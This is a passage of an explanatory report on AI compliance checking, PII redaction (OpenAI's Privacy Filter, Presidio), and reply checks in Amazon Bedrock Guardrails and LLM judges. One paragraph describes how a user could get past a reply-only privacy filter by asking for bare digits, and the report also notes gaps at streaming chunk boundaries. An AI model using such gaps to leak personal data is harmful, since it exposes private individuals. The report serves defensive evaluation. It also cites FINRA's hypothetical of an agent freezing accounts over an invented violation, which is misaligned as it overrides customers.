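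Two limitations could considerably affect the study's figures. The standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so it may have cut off the decisive clause of a long rule, in which case deleting the rule removed little useful information. All five models are also open-weight and date from 2024. Newer models may follow a supplied rule more closely, but they also know more law, so deleting a well-known rule might change even fewer of their verdicts.

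Sensitivity also varies with the task. On a test that checks statements against contract excerpts, the same changes altered 32% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, and its accuracy was 79%. A statement and its contract excerpt are more closely linked than a typical case and regulation, which may explain why more verdicts changed. A company would therefore learn more from testing a checker on its own documents than from a published score.

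Sadhu and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the rule. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve any model's accuracy, and it lowered Qwen's by 2.8 points on the cases where the rule had seemed to matter least. Adjusting the models' internal activations did not help either.

### False alarms when most documents comply

Half the cases in that test were violations, but an office that checks routine documents may find very few. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents break a rule, and a checker is right about 90% of the violations and 90% of the compliant documents:

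| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Compliant documents | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 98 are false. The checker's recall is 90%, but its precision is only 18/116, or 15.5%. In general, if v is the share of documents that break the rule, r is the recall and f is the share of compliant documents that the checker wrongly flags, then

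precision = r·v / (r·v + f·(1 − v))

If v were 50%, the same checker would have a precision of 90%, so a vendor could truthfully quote that figure from a balanced test. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the checker classifies 90% of the 1,000 documents correctly, while a program that passed every document would classify 98% correctly and find no violations.

The checker could still save reviewers much work, because they would read 116 documents instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 violations. However, about five in six flags would be wrong, and reviewers who keep dismissing false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. If nobody reviewed the flags, 98 compliant documents would be rejected. For half the flags to be right at the same recall, the checker could wrongly flag only 18 of the 980 compliant documents, or 1.8%.

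A second checker could review the cases the first one flagged. If its errors were independent of the first one's, about 16 real violations and 10 false alarms would remain. Two language models trained on similar text probably make many of the same errors, so the actual gain would be smaller.

The Big Four trial was an easier setting because 75 of the 183 answers used to calculate the published percentages were failures. The checker wrongly flagged 25 of the other 108, or 23%. If only 2% of the answers had been failures, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 7% instead of 72%.

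### Regulations as executable code

Another approach is to turn the regulation into a computer program and use a language model only to establish the facts. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to cases under privacy and AI law, though developers can also check a chatbot's replies against formal rules.

GPT-5 first writes each article of the law as code with two main conditions, one for whether the article applies and one for whether the case complies with it. The code also records the article's effects on other articles, such as exceptions. A model then scores the code on five criteria, including whether it covers the exceptions, and GPT-5 revises it up to ten times. The code comes with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

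For each new case, the system expands these questions to cover who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, uses the case file to answer each question as true, false or unknown. The program then runs the code and reports a violation if the article applies and the compliance condition fails.

The timing of disclosure matters in one of the paper's Korean cases. In June 2020, an agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images to 24 companies. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires an organisation that does this to disclose the details so that people can check them at any time. The agency did not publish them until 20 October 2021. A language model classified the agency as compliant because the details were public. Code-as-Auditor checked whether the agency had disclosed them in June 2020, found that it had not, and reported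 a violation.

In another case, GPT-5 missed a violation by an organisation that told people about a data breach soon after its investigation ended. The duty to notify them "without delay" had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach.

Kim and colleagues report recall and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the approximate precision can be calculated from the two. For comparison, they also asked Qwen2.5 7B to judge the cases directly:

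| Law | Recall, direct question | Precision, direct question | Recall, Code-as-Auditor | Precision, Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0% | 30% | 84.5% | 98% |
| GDPR | 72.8% | 31% | 74.7% | 52% |
| Korean privacy act | 87.5% | 18% | 80.0% | 42% |

The main benefit is therefore far fewer invented violations, although the code missed more real ones under two of the three laws. The Korean cases are the most realistic of the three sets because they come from 406 published decisions by the country's privacy regulator. More than half of the flags in those cases were still false. GPT-5 had summarised the decisions, which may have removed some of the confusing detail in the original files.

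A strong model gains much less from the method. On a test about US telemarketing rules, GPT-5 alone scored 90.7% and Code-as-Auditor 92.0%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Qwen2.5 7B alone scored only 44.6%. Companies that want to run a small, cheap model would benefit most. A lawyer can also see which condition failed more easily by reading the code than by reading a free-text verdict.

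The verdict depends on the rule by design, because without the article there is no code to run. But a mistranslated article could produce the same error in every case, and Kim and colleagues concede that their checks do not establish that the code preserves the statute's meaning. More checking did not always help, as the F1 score on the Korean cases was 16.3 points lower after 14 rounds of revision than after about ten. A language model still has to decide from the file whether, for example, somebody acted "without delay".

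When a condition is unproven for lack of evidence, Code-as-Auditor does not report a violation, but the Big Four checker does. Both choices are reasonable in their settings, because a regulator normally has to prove a violation before imposing a fine, while a customer can expect a vendor to document its security. Either system would be safer if it showed "no evidence" as a separate result, so that somebody could ask for the missing document before accusing or clearing anyone.

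### What US financial supervisors expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists misinterpreted rules and policies among the risks of hallucination. FINRA's existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. One of them, Rule 3110, requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. If a firm uses generative AI in that system, its procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model".

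The word "may" leaves firms a lot of discretion, and the report sets no maximum error rate. FINRA suggests that firms test a model's accuracy and reliability, log prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used, and have people review its output.

FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The regulator warned that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors. For example, an agent that invented a violation might then freeze the customer's account. FINRA's suggestions include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, and making clear who can shut them down.

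The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also included firms' policies for monitoring their use of AI in its examination priorities for fiscal year 2026, Corporate Compliance Insights reports. According to Wealth Solutions Report, the SEC's checks cover AI in anti-money-laundering work and how firms integrate compliance software.

A firm that follows the logging advice in FINRA's 2026 report could also test whether its compliance checker's verdicts depend on the rule. It could rerun a sample of logged prompts with the obligation reversed or a deadline changed, and count how many verdicts change. The report does not suggest this test, but it would take little extra work and require no answer key. If few verdicts change, the original ones could still be right, but the firm would have good reason to have a lawyer check the cases that fall under recently amended rules.

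## Removing personal data from text: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Redaction software finds personal data in a text and masks, replaces or removes it, which is a narrower job than checking compliance. Programmers wrote the first such tools long before chatbots, to remove personal data from medical records. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free language model that only marks personal data, and researchers have since compared it with the older tools.

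### Patterns and checksums

The simplest tools use patterns that describe the form of a string. A pattern for email addresses might require some letters or digits, an @ sign, a domain and an ending of at least two letters. Patterns are fast and predictable, but they find only the formats their author thought of. A pattern for ten-digit phone numbers would miss a number spelled out in words and might flag a ten-digit order number.

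A checksum reduces such false alarms for card numbers. The last digit of a card number depends on the others, so software can test whether the digits fit together. Nuix's *Appendix*, a list of card formats from a maker of document-search software, includes the Visa test number 4564 7171 2104 1114. The usual method, the Luhn check, doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9:

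| Digit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The values add up to 50, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 51 and the number would fail.

About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check, so it removes roughly 90% of the false alarms they would cause. Passing does not show that a card exists, since the test number passes too. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector that requires the Luhn check and ignores the numbers that banks reserve for testing. Phone numbers and US social security numbers have no check digit, so the software has to rely on their format and the surrounding words.

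### Presidio and name recognition

Names have no fixed format or checksum, so developers find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that are probably names of people, places or organisations. Microsoft's *Presidio* describes a widely used free tool that combines this method with patterns, checksums and nearby words. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, a US bank account number can be any number of 8 to 17 digits, so nearby words such as "account" matter a great deal for identifying one.

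Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested patterns and Presidio on 100 invented résumés. Each contained nine items of personal data, including the applicant's name, which the software knew in advance. In every résumé, patterns alone caught eight of the nine items (88.9%) and missed the name of the person giving a reference. If each résumé had listed two such people, it would have contained 11 items, and the same patterns would have caught 82% of them.

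Adding name recognition raised the figure to 100%. It took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé, which is negligible compared with the nine seconds for a typical language model call. Name recognition tends to mistake the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name, so the researchers gave the software a list of words to ignore.

The perfect score comes from an easy test. All the résumés followed one template and used only five names for the references, and the researchers fitted their patterns and list of ignored words to these résumés. Name-recognition models often do worse on names that are rare in their training data.

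### How Privacy Filter labels a sentence

To build Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) first trained a small model to predict text, as it would for a chatbot. It then replaced the part that chooses the next token with one that labels each token already in the text. It also let the model use the words on both sides of a token, whereas a chatbot model uses only those before it. Finally, it trained the model on public and synthetic texts with the personal data labelled. A GPT-5 model supplied labels where the public texts lacked them.

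The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token. In each of its eight layers, the token passes through four of 128 small sub-networks, called experts. The model can therefore run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a company does not have to send its text to an outside service for redaction.

Privacy Filter looks for eight categories of personal data: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. An item can span several tokens, so each token's label gives both the category and the token's position in the item: beginning (B), inside (I), end (E), or single (S) if the item has only one token. Tokens that are not personal data are labeled O, for "outside". Eight categories with four positions each, plus O, make 33 labels.

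In this example, each word or group of digits counts as one token:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Call | O |
| Ana | S-private_person |
| on | O |
| 212 | B-private_phone |
| 555 | I-private_phone |
| 0142 | E-private_phone |

The redacted sentence would read "Call [PRIVATE_PERSON] on [PRIVATE_PHONE]".

Choosing the most likely label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the phone number:

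| Token | Most likely label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | B, 0.9 | O, 0.1 |
| 555 | O, 0.6 | I, 0.4 |
| 0142 | E, 0.8 | O, 0.2 |

The most likely labels are B, O and E, but an item that has begun must end before an O can follow. Only two sequences in this table are valid. B-I-E has a score of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288, and O-O-O has a score of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.012. The software chooses B-I-E because its score is higher, and so masks the whole number even though O was the most likely label for the middle part.

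Viterbi decoding finds the best valid label sequence without listing every possible one. With 33 labels, six tokens have about 1.3 billion possible label sequences. The method moves through the sentence from left to right. For each label the current token could have, it keeps only the best valid sequence ending in that label, so each step needs at most 33 × 33 comparisons.

### Benchmark scores

OpenAI's best-known result is on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages. Privacy Filter had a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.960.

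OpenAI then looked for errors in the benchmark. GPT-5.4 reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. Excluding the disputed items raised the F1 score to 0.974. This correction could only raise the score, because the review covered only the filter's apparent false alarms, not items that both the benchmark and the filter had missed.

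These scores count tokens, so a filter that masks most of an address gets most of the credit. When OpenAI counted only complete items with exact boundaries, the F1 score was 0.926 before the correction and 0.942 after it.

The score was much lower on SPY, a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions:

| Share of SPY training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
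| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

Most of the initial shortfall is in precision, because SPY labels only the data of the person asking the question. If a patient mentions her doctor by name, masking the doctor's name counts as an error, although many hospitals would want it masked. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to follow SPY's labeling policy as well as to recognize its unfamiliar account numbers. A company should expect a similar gain only if it can label examples consistently according to its own policy.

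### A chatbot's one-line answer

Privacy Filter relies heavily on words that reveal what a number is. OpenAI tested it on short English examples such as "442 222 47571", with the clue "my home landline number" before the number, after it or missing. Recall varied a lot by category:

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
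| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |

A filter can recognise an email address by its form alone, but a bare string of digits could be a part number, so masking every such string would remove a lot of harmless text.

This is a serious weakness for chatbots. Suppose somebody asks for Maria Jensen's phone number and the chatbot replies with only the digits. The words that identify them as a phone number are in the question, so a filter that checks only the reply would miss about 68% of such numbers, if OpenAI's figures carry over. If the chatbot wrote "Her phone number is" before the digits, the filter would miss about 8%. A user who wanted to evade the filter could ask for only the digits.

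One remedy is to give the filter both the question and the reply, then mask only the reply. This puts the clue before the number, though OpenAI does not report testing it. Another is to run a pattern for phone numbers alongside the model. *StreamProfileBench* (2026), a benchmark for inferring people's profiles from their text, used a similar combination before its data was released. A language model marked the personal data, and patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers ran on every text in case the model refused or missed something.

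Privacy Filter's recall was 0.674 for examples with digits spelled out as words and 0.631 for examples with unusual spacing. Simple patterns would also miss many of these examples, so they do not help much against disguised data.

### Independent comparisons

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared the model with three other tools, none of them fine-tuned for the test data. GLiNER is a small model that looks for whatever categories the user names, and GPT-4o is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. These are the F1 scores on English text, counting only items with exact boundaries:

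| Test data | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron, general | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel, financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six datasets. Its lead over the other tools was largest on PII-Masking-300k, the benchmark OpenAI features in its announcement, but it did worse than GLiNER and GPT-4o on the medical and legal questions. Its average F1 score was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for physical addresses and 0.40 for names.

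Privacy Filter raised many false alarms. Its precision on the medical questions was 0.324, so about two in three flagged items did not match a label, though some of these mismatches are due to SPY's narrow labelling.

Uppala also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. It outperformed Privacy Filter on English synthetic data with about 500 labelled examples, and on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish with 100. Uppala appears to have accepted overlapping matches from XLM-RoBERTa while requiring exact boundaries from Privacy Filter, which favours XLM-RoBERTa. Uppala also did not fine-tune Privacy Filter, and OpenAI's results on SPY suggest that fine-tuning would have improved it quickly.

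These six sets all contain invented personal data, mostly in short texts. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 longer, hand-labelled documents, about half of them based on real ones. Some items, such as passwords, must be removed, while others are labelled "contextual", meaning that a reasonable person might keep or remove them.

The R-Score is the number of mandatory items a tool masks, divided by the total number of mandatory items plus penalties for false alarms and badly placed boundaries. If a document has ten mandatory items, and a tool masks eight of them and three harmless phrases, the score is about 8 / (10 + 3), or 0.62. Masking a contextual item cleanly usually has no effect on the score.

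Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the same as the best small model of its type, while the largest general-purpose models reached 0.71. On a subset of 48 documents, those large models scored 0.81 and the majority decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77. A large model may therefore be the better choice for a few sensitive documents, but it costs far more to run on every reply. Unless the company hosts the model itself, it also has to send the unredacted text to another firm.

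The 85 volunteers removed 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some people masked nearly every contextual item, and others masked almost none. No default setting could satisfy both groups, so a company has to decide what it wants removed before it can say how well a filter works.

### Languages, distant references and over-redaction

Results for languages other than English conflict. On OpenAI's synthetic texts, Privacy Filter had an F1 score of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian, and its lowest score was 0.758, for Hausa. Uppala found that it failed almost completely on Persian (0.038), which uses the Arabic script, and on Ukrainian (0.027), which uses Cyrillic.

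The choice of text probably explains much of this difference. Uppala's multilingual test measured how well the filter finds people's names in encyclopedic and news text, much of which concerns public figures, but OpenAI trained the filter to mark private individuals. The filter scored only 0.397 even in English. It scored 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese despite their Latin script, although OpenAI reports over 0.92 for both languages on personal data. Uppala's test therefore does not show that the filter fails on private data in Persian or Ukrainian.

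OpenAI reports that, in a test with a clue before each item, the filter's recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 and 0.821 in 11 other languages. A company that serves customers in Turkish would miss far more personal data than it would expect from the headline score.

The filter's recall fell as the distance grew between a piece of personal data and the text that identifies it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI suspects that its training data contained too few such cases, but the model's design probably also sets a limit. Each layer connects a token only with the 128 tokens on either side. If that holds for all eight layers, information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in each direction, or roughly two pages. In that case, a definition on the first page could not help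 the model recognize a number on the tenth, even though the model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Privacy Filter also masks text that it should leave alone. In a sample business email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the names and phone number, but also a product's launch date and a project file number. OpenAI defines the date category as dates that identify a private person, which a product's launch date does not. The recipient of the redacted email would no longer know the launch date, which was the main point of the message.

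### Putting a filter on the output

Yashwant and colleagues placed their filter before the language model, which keeps personal data out of the model provider's systems and logs. A company also needs a filter after the model to catch personal data that the model has memorised or found on the web. Amazon Web Services' *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter that works on either prompts or replies and combines machine learning with a company's own patterns. It can block the text or mask the personal data in it. Blocking is safer if the filter has found only part of an address, but it denies the user the rest of the answer.

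A company that masks has to choose what to put in place of the data. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* lists several options, which would treat Ana's phone number as follows:

| Method | What remains | Can the company restore the number? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nothing | No |
| Replace | A label such as PHONE_NUMBER | Only if it keeps a separate record |
| Mask | 212 555 **** | No, though part of it stays visible |
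| Hash | A code calculated from the number | Not directly |
| Encrypt | Scrambled text | Yes, with the key |

An attacker could recover a ten-digit phone number from its hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, since there are at most ten billion. Adding a secret value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

Numbered placeholders preserve more of the meaning than a single label does. If a reply mentions two people, PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 show who did what. Yashwant and colleagues give each distinct string its own number, so "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 but "Andre" alone becomes PERSON_2, as if they were different people. Privacy Filter's standard output uses the same label for every private person, but the tool can also report where each item starts and ends, so a developer can add the numbers.

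To restore the original values, the software keeps a table that links each one to its placeholder. A personnel manager could then see Ana's number in a reply, while a warehouse worker would see only the placeholder. The software has to check the user's access rights before it fills in the value, and the company has to protect the table or encryption key as carefully as the original data.

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying text while the model is still writing it, which makes filtering harder. If the filter checks "Call Ana on 212 555" before the last four digits arrive, it may let the fragment through, and the software cannot retract text already on the screen. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the first, the software holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. In the second, it sends text immediately and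 checks it in the background, blocking only what follows after it detects a problem. AWS does not support masking in the second mode.

Larger chunks mean fewer checks but a longer wait. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives an example that collects 50 tokens before each check. A phone number can fall across a boundary at any chunk size, so the software should hold back the end of each chunk and check it again with the next one. Privacy Filter also needs this overlap because a clue after a phone number raises recall from 0.318 to 0.574. For a one-line reply, it is simplest to wait until the model has finished before checking.

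A developer can also tune Privacy Filter towards recall or precision through six settings in the Viterbi step. These settings make it easier or harder for the filter to start, continue or end a masked item. In the example above, B-I-E scored 24 times as high as O-O-O, so a setting that penalised the start of an item would have to cut the B-I-E score more than 24-fold before the filter left the number unmasked. A hospital that wants to share old conversations with researchers would probably choose high recall and accept the loss of some harmless text. For a shop's AI assistant, too many false alarms could make answers about deliveries useless.

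### What remains after redaction

OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and recommends keeping human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. Presidio's documentation has a similar warning. Both tools can miss items, and a person may still be identifiable even after a filter removes everything it was designed to find.

Privacy Filter's eight categories do not include age, occupation or family, so a text can still identify someone after the filter masks their name. For example, a clinic's assistant might write that "[PRIVATE_PERSON], a 34-year-old midwife with twin daughters, has Crohn's disease". Readers who know the clinic also know the town. If 20 midwives work there, perhaps one or two are 34, and a neighbour would know which of them has twins. Masking these details would protect the midwife better, but a doctor may need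 her age and occupation.

Yashwant and colleagues leave the city, state and employer in their résumés because a language model needs them to write a profile. They note that city and state do not identify anyone on their own, but might when combined with an employer and a list of skills. *RedactionBench* does not yet test for this kind of re-identification. *StreamProfileBench* gives an idea of how much information can remain after masking, since it masks ten kinds of personal data and leaves every other character unchanged so that models can still infer the users' profiles.

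A filter that checks only the text also cannot apply contextual integrity, because it has no information about the recipient or the purpose. It does not check whether statements are true either, and a false statement can cause it to misclassify personal data. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mark private people's phone numbers and leave public information in place. When Gemini gave the mobile number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer, as a pharmacy's WhatsApp contact, the reply made a private number look like a business one. Privacy Filter, working as intended, would probably have left the number in that reply.

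## Scoring a reply before the user sees it

Response scoring catches some of what redaction misses, because it checks whether a reply is true or at least supported. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells two such checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that developers can apply to language models from Amazon or other companies. One gives the reply a groundedness score, and the other tests it against rules written in logic.

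### From a draft to a decision

Suppose a thief steals a clinic's laptop containing patient records, and the manager asks an AI assistant when she has to report it. The assistant retrieves parts of the GDPR and drafts a reply: "Article 34 of the GDPR gives you 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. The minimum fine for notifying late is €10,000. You do not have to tell the patients, because the laptop was encrypted."

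Before the manager sees this, the software splits it into claims, looks for evidence on each, scores how well the evidence supports it and decides what to do:

| Claim | Evidence in the GDPR | Support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic has 72 hours to notify the regulator | Article 33 sets this deadline | Strong | Show |
| The deadline is in Article 34 | Article 34 is about telling the people affected | Contradicted | Correct to Article 33 |
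| The minimum fine is €10,000 | None; the GDPR sets only maximum fines | None | Withhold |
| The clinic need not tell the patients | Article 34 has an exemption for data that encryption makes unreadable | Depends on the facts | Send to a person |

The last claim needs a person because encryption protects the patients only if the thief does not also have the password.

A simpler system scores the whole reply at once and then shows or blocks all of it. Blocking this draft would hide both the invented fine and the correct deadline from the manager.

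### Amazon's groundedness score

Amazon launched its groundedness check in July 2024. As AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains, the developer supplies a source text, the user's question and the reply. The software scores the reply separately for grounding, meaning agreement with the source, and relevance to the question. If the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks about Japan, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score.

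The developer sets a minimum for each score, anywhere from 0 to 0.99. With both minimums at 0.7, the software blocks any reply that scores below 0.7 on either measure. A higher minimum blocks more unsupported replies, but also more good ones.

Another of Amazon's examples is closer to a legal error. A bank's source text gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the reply calls it a transaction charge. The reply counts as ungrounded even though the number is right.

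Developers can choose between two versions of the check. In the older one, anything the source does not state lowers the score, even a reasonable inference. The newer version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing, and gives more consistent scores to replies that say the same thing in different words. The two versions can score the same reply differently, and AWS advises developers to retest their minimum scores on their own data before they switch.

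The source text can have at most 100,000 characters. The GDPR is longer than that, so the developer has to select passages, and the score depends on which ones they choose. If the software retrieves Article 34 but not Article 33, the correct deadline will look unsupported. If it retrieves an outdated version of a law, a reply that repeats the old rule will score well. The check might still have helped New York's business chatbot, because its worst answers probably came from the model's memory rather than the city's pages.

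### Rules written in logic

For the second check, which Amazon calls Automated Reasoning, a developer uploads a document such as a leave policy or a set of mortgage rules. A language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which the developer reviews and tests, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* Language models then translate each reply into the same variables, and a logic program checks whether the reply follows from the rules.

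AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes the translation as an if-then statement. The "if" part contains premises, such as facts the user has given, and the "then" part contains the claims to test. A simplified policy on data breaches might have two rules. An organisation must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and a notification is on time if it comes within 72 hours. Three statements would then produce three different findings:

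| Statement | Premise | Claim | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The breach puts patients at risk, so you must notify the regulator." | risk = true | must_notify = true | Valid |
| "You found out 80 hours ago, so you are still on time." | hours = 80 | on_time = true | Invalid |
| "You must notify the regulator." | none | must_notify = true | Satisfiable |

"Satisfiable" means that the claim is true in some circumstances and false in others. The third statement leaves out the exception for breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk, which could matter for an encrypted laptop. It might still get a high groundedness score because it closely resembles the text of the law. The software also returns one example in which the claim holds and one in which it fails, so the assistant can add the missing condition or ask the manager about it.

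The other four findings are that the premises or rules contradict each other, that the problem is too complex to solve, that the text has several plausible translations, and that nothing in the text relates to the policy. The check only reports these findings and never blocks a reply, so the developer's software has to act on them. AWS suggests sending an invalid reply back to the model with the rule it broke, then checking the new version, with a limit of two to five rounds.

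The main limitation is that "valid" covers only what the variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The check may find this valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. If the breach policy has no variable for fines, the software lists the €10,000 minimum as untranslated and does not test it. This makes invented rules harder to catch, because a model can easily invent one on a subject that nobody thought to encode.

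A setup mistake can also disable the check without an error message. In one of Amazon's interfaces, the software skips the check if the developer has not tagged the text, but the request still succeeds. The only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero.

### Amazon's 99% figure

AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not explain how Amazon measured the figure in its title. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure more narrowly, as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), nearly all of whom work at AWS, give the technical account in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They report more than 99% soundness and a near-zero rate of false positives in identifying valid statements.

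Soundness measures how rarely the system passes a statement that does not follow from the rules, but not how many correct statements it fails to confirm. A checker that confirmed only the 10 most obvious replies in every 100 could be perfectly sound, and the other 90 would need rewriting or review. Amazon also tested its own product here, so a company should measure both kinds of error on its own questions.

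The logic is exact, so most errors probably come from the translation. Amazon's software translates each statement several times and reports an ambiguity if the translations disagree. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool, added in June 2026, that rewrites the descriptions of variables to make such disagreements rarer. But if every translation contains the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

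### A second model as judge

Many developers ask a second language model whether the evidence supports a claim. This is more flexible than logic-based checking because nobody has to write rules first. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models as judges on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each model got the full decision and one claim, and had to judge whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain the information.

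The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and all but one of the others reached at least 90%. The study had earlier used the same model to extract examples from legal briefs, and the model seems to have written the test claims too, which may have raised its score.

Accuracy hides the error that matters most here, which is to pass an unsupported claim:

| Judges' verdict | Claims the decision supports | Claims it refutes | Claims it does not contain |
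|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| Refuted | 2.0% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| Not found | 0.2% | 1.4% | 79.2% |

On average, the seven models passed claims with no support in the decision more than three times as often as claims that the decision contradicted. A model needs only one conflicting sentence to find a contradiction, but it has to check the whole document to establish that a claim has no support. Llama 3.3 70B judged 81% of all claims correctly but passed 49% of those with no support. The invented €10,000 fine is also an unsupported claim, because the GDPR doesn't mention it.

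Half the test claims were refuted, a quarter supported and a quarter not found. With that mix, about 80% of the "supported" verdicts would be correct. That share would be higher for an assistant that rarely invents anything.

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that fooled at least six models and found that the models sometimes relied on prior knowledge. One claim described a criminal appeal as being about leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but models with prior knowledge of that section accepted the claim. The description is accurate, so this error would not mislead a reader. If the law were amended, however, a model relying on prior knowledge could approve a claim that states the old rule.

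Different judge models often fail on different claims. Of the claims, 290 were misjudged by at least three of the seven models, but only eight were misjudged by all seven. Using several judges should therefore help, particularly if they come from different developers.

### The model's stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is takes far fewer resources, but the answer may be of little use. Average stated confidence was 0.91 when the models invented Saudi article numbers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) found the same average for GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, when it chose a wrong legal authority.

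A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative. When Demir discarded every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90, GPT-6 Luna's wrong choices fell to about the level that a separate checking model achieved. In the Saudi benchmark, a cut-off of 0.8 would have helped little. A useful cut-off may therefore exist for a given model and task, but a developer can find it only by testing on answers already known to be right or wrong.

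### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Guesses often differ from one attempt to the next. Das and colleagues mention a related tool, SelfCheckGPT, which also checks several outputs of one model for inconsistency. Developers can use either method when they have no source text to compare the reply with.

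The software first collects, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. "72 hours" and "three days" belong together even though they share no words. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

Suppose the ten answers about the breach deadline fall into three groups:

| Answer | Number | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
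| 72 hours, or three days | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 30 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

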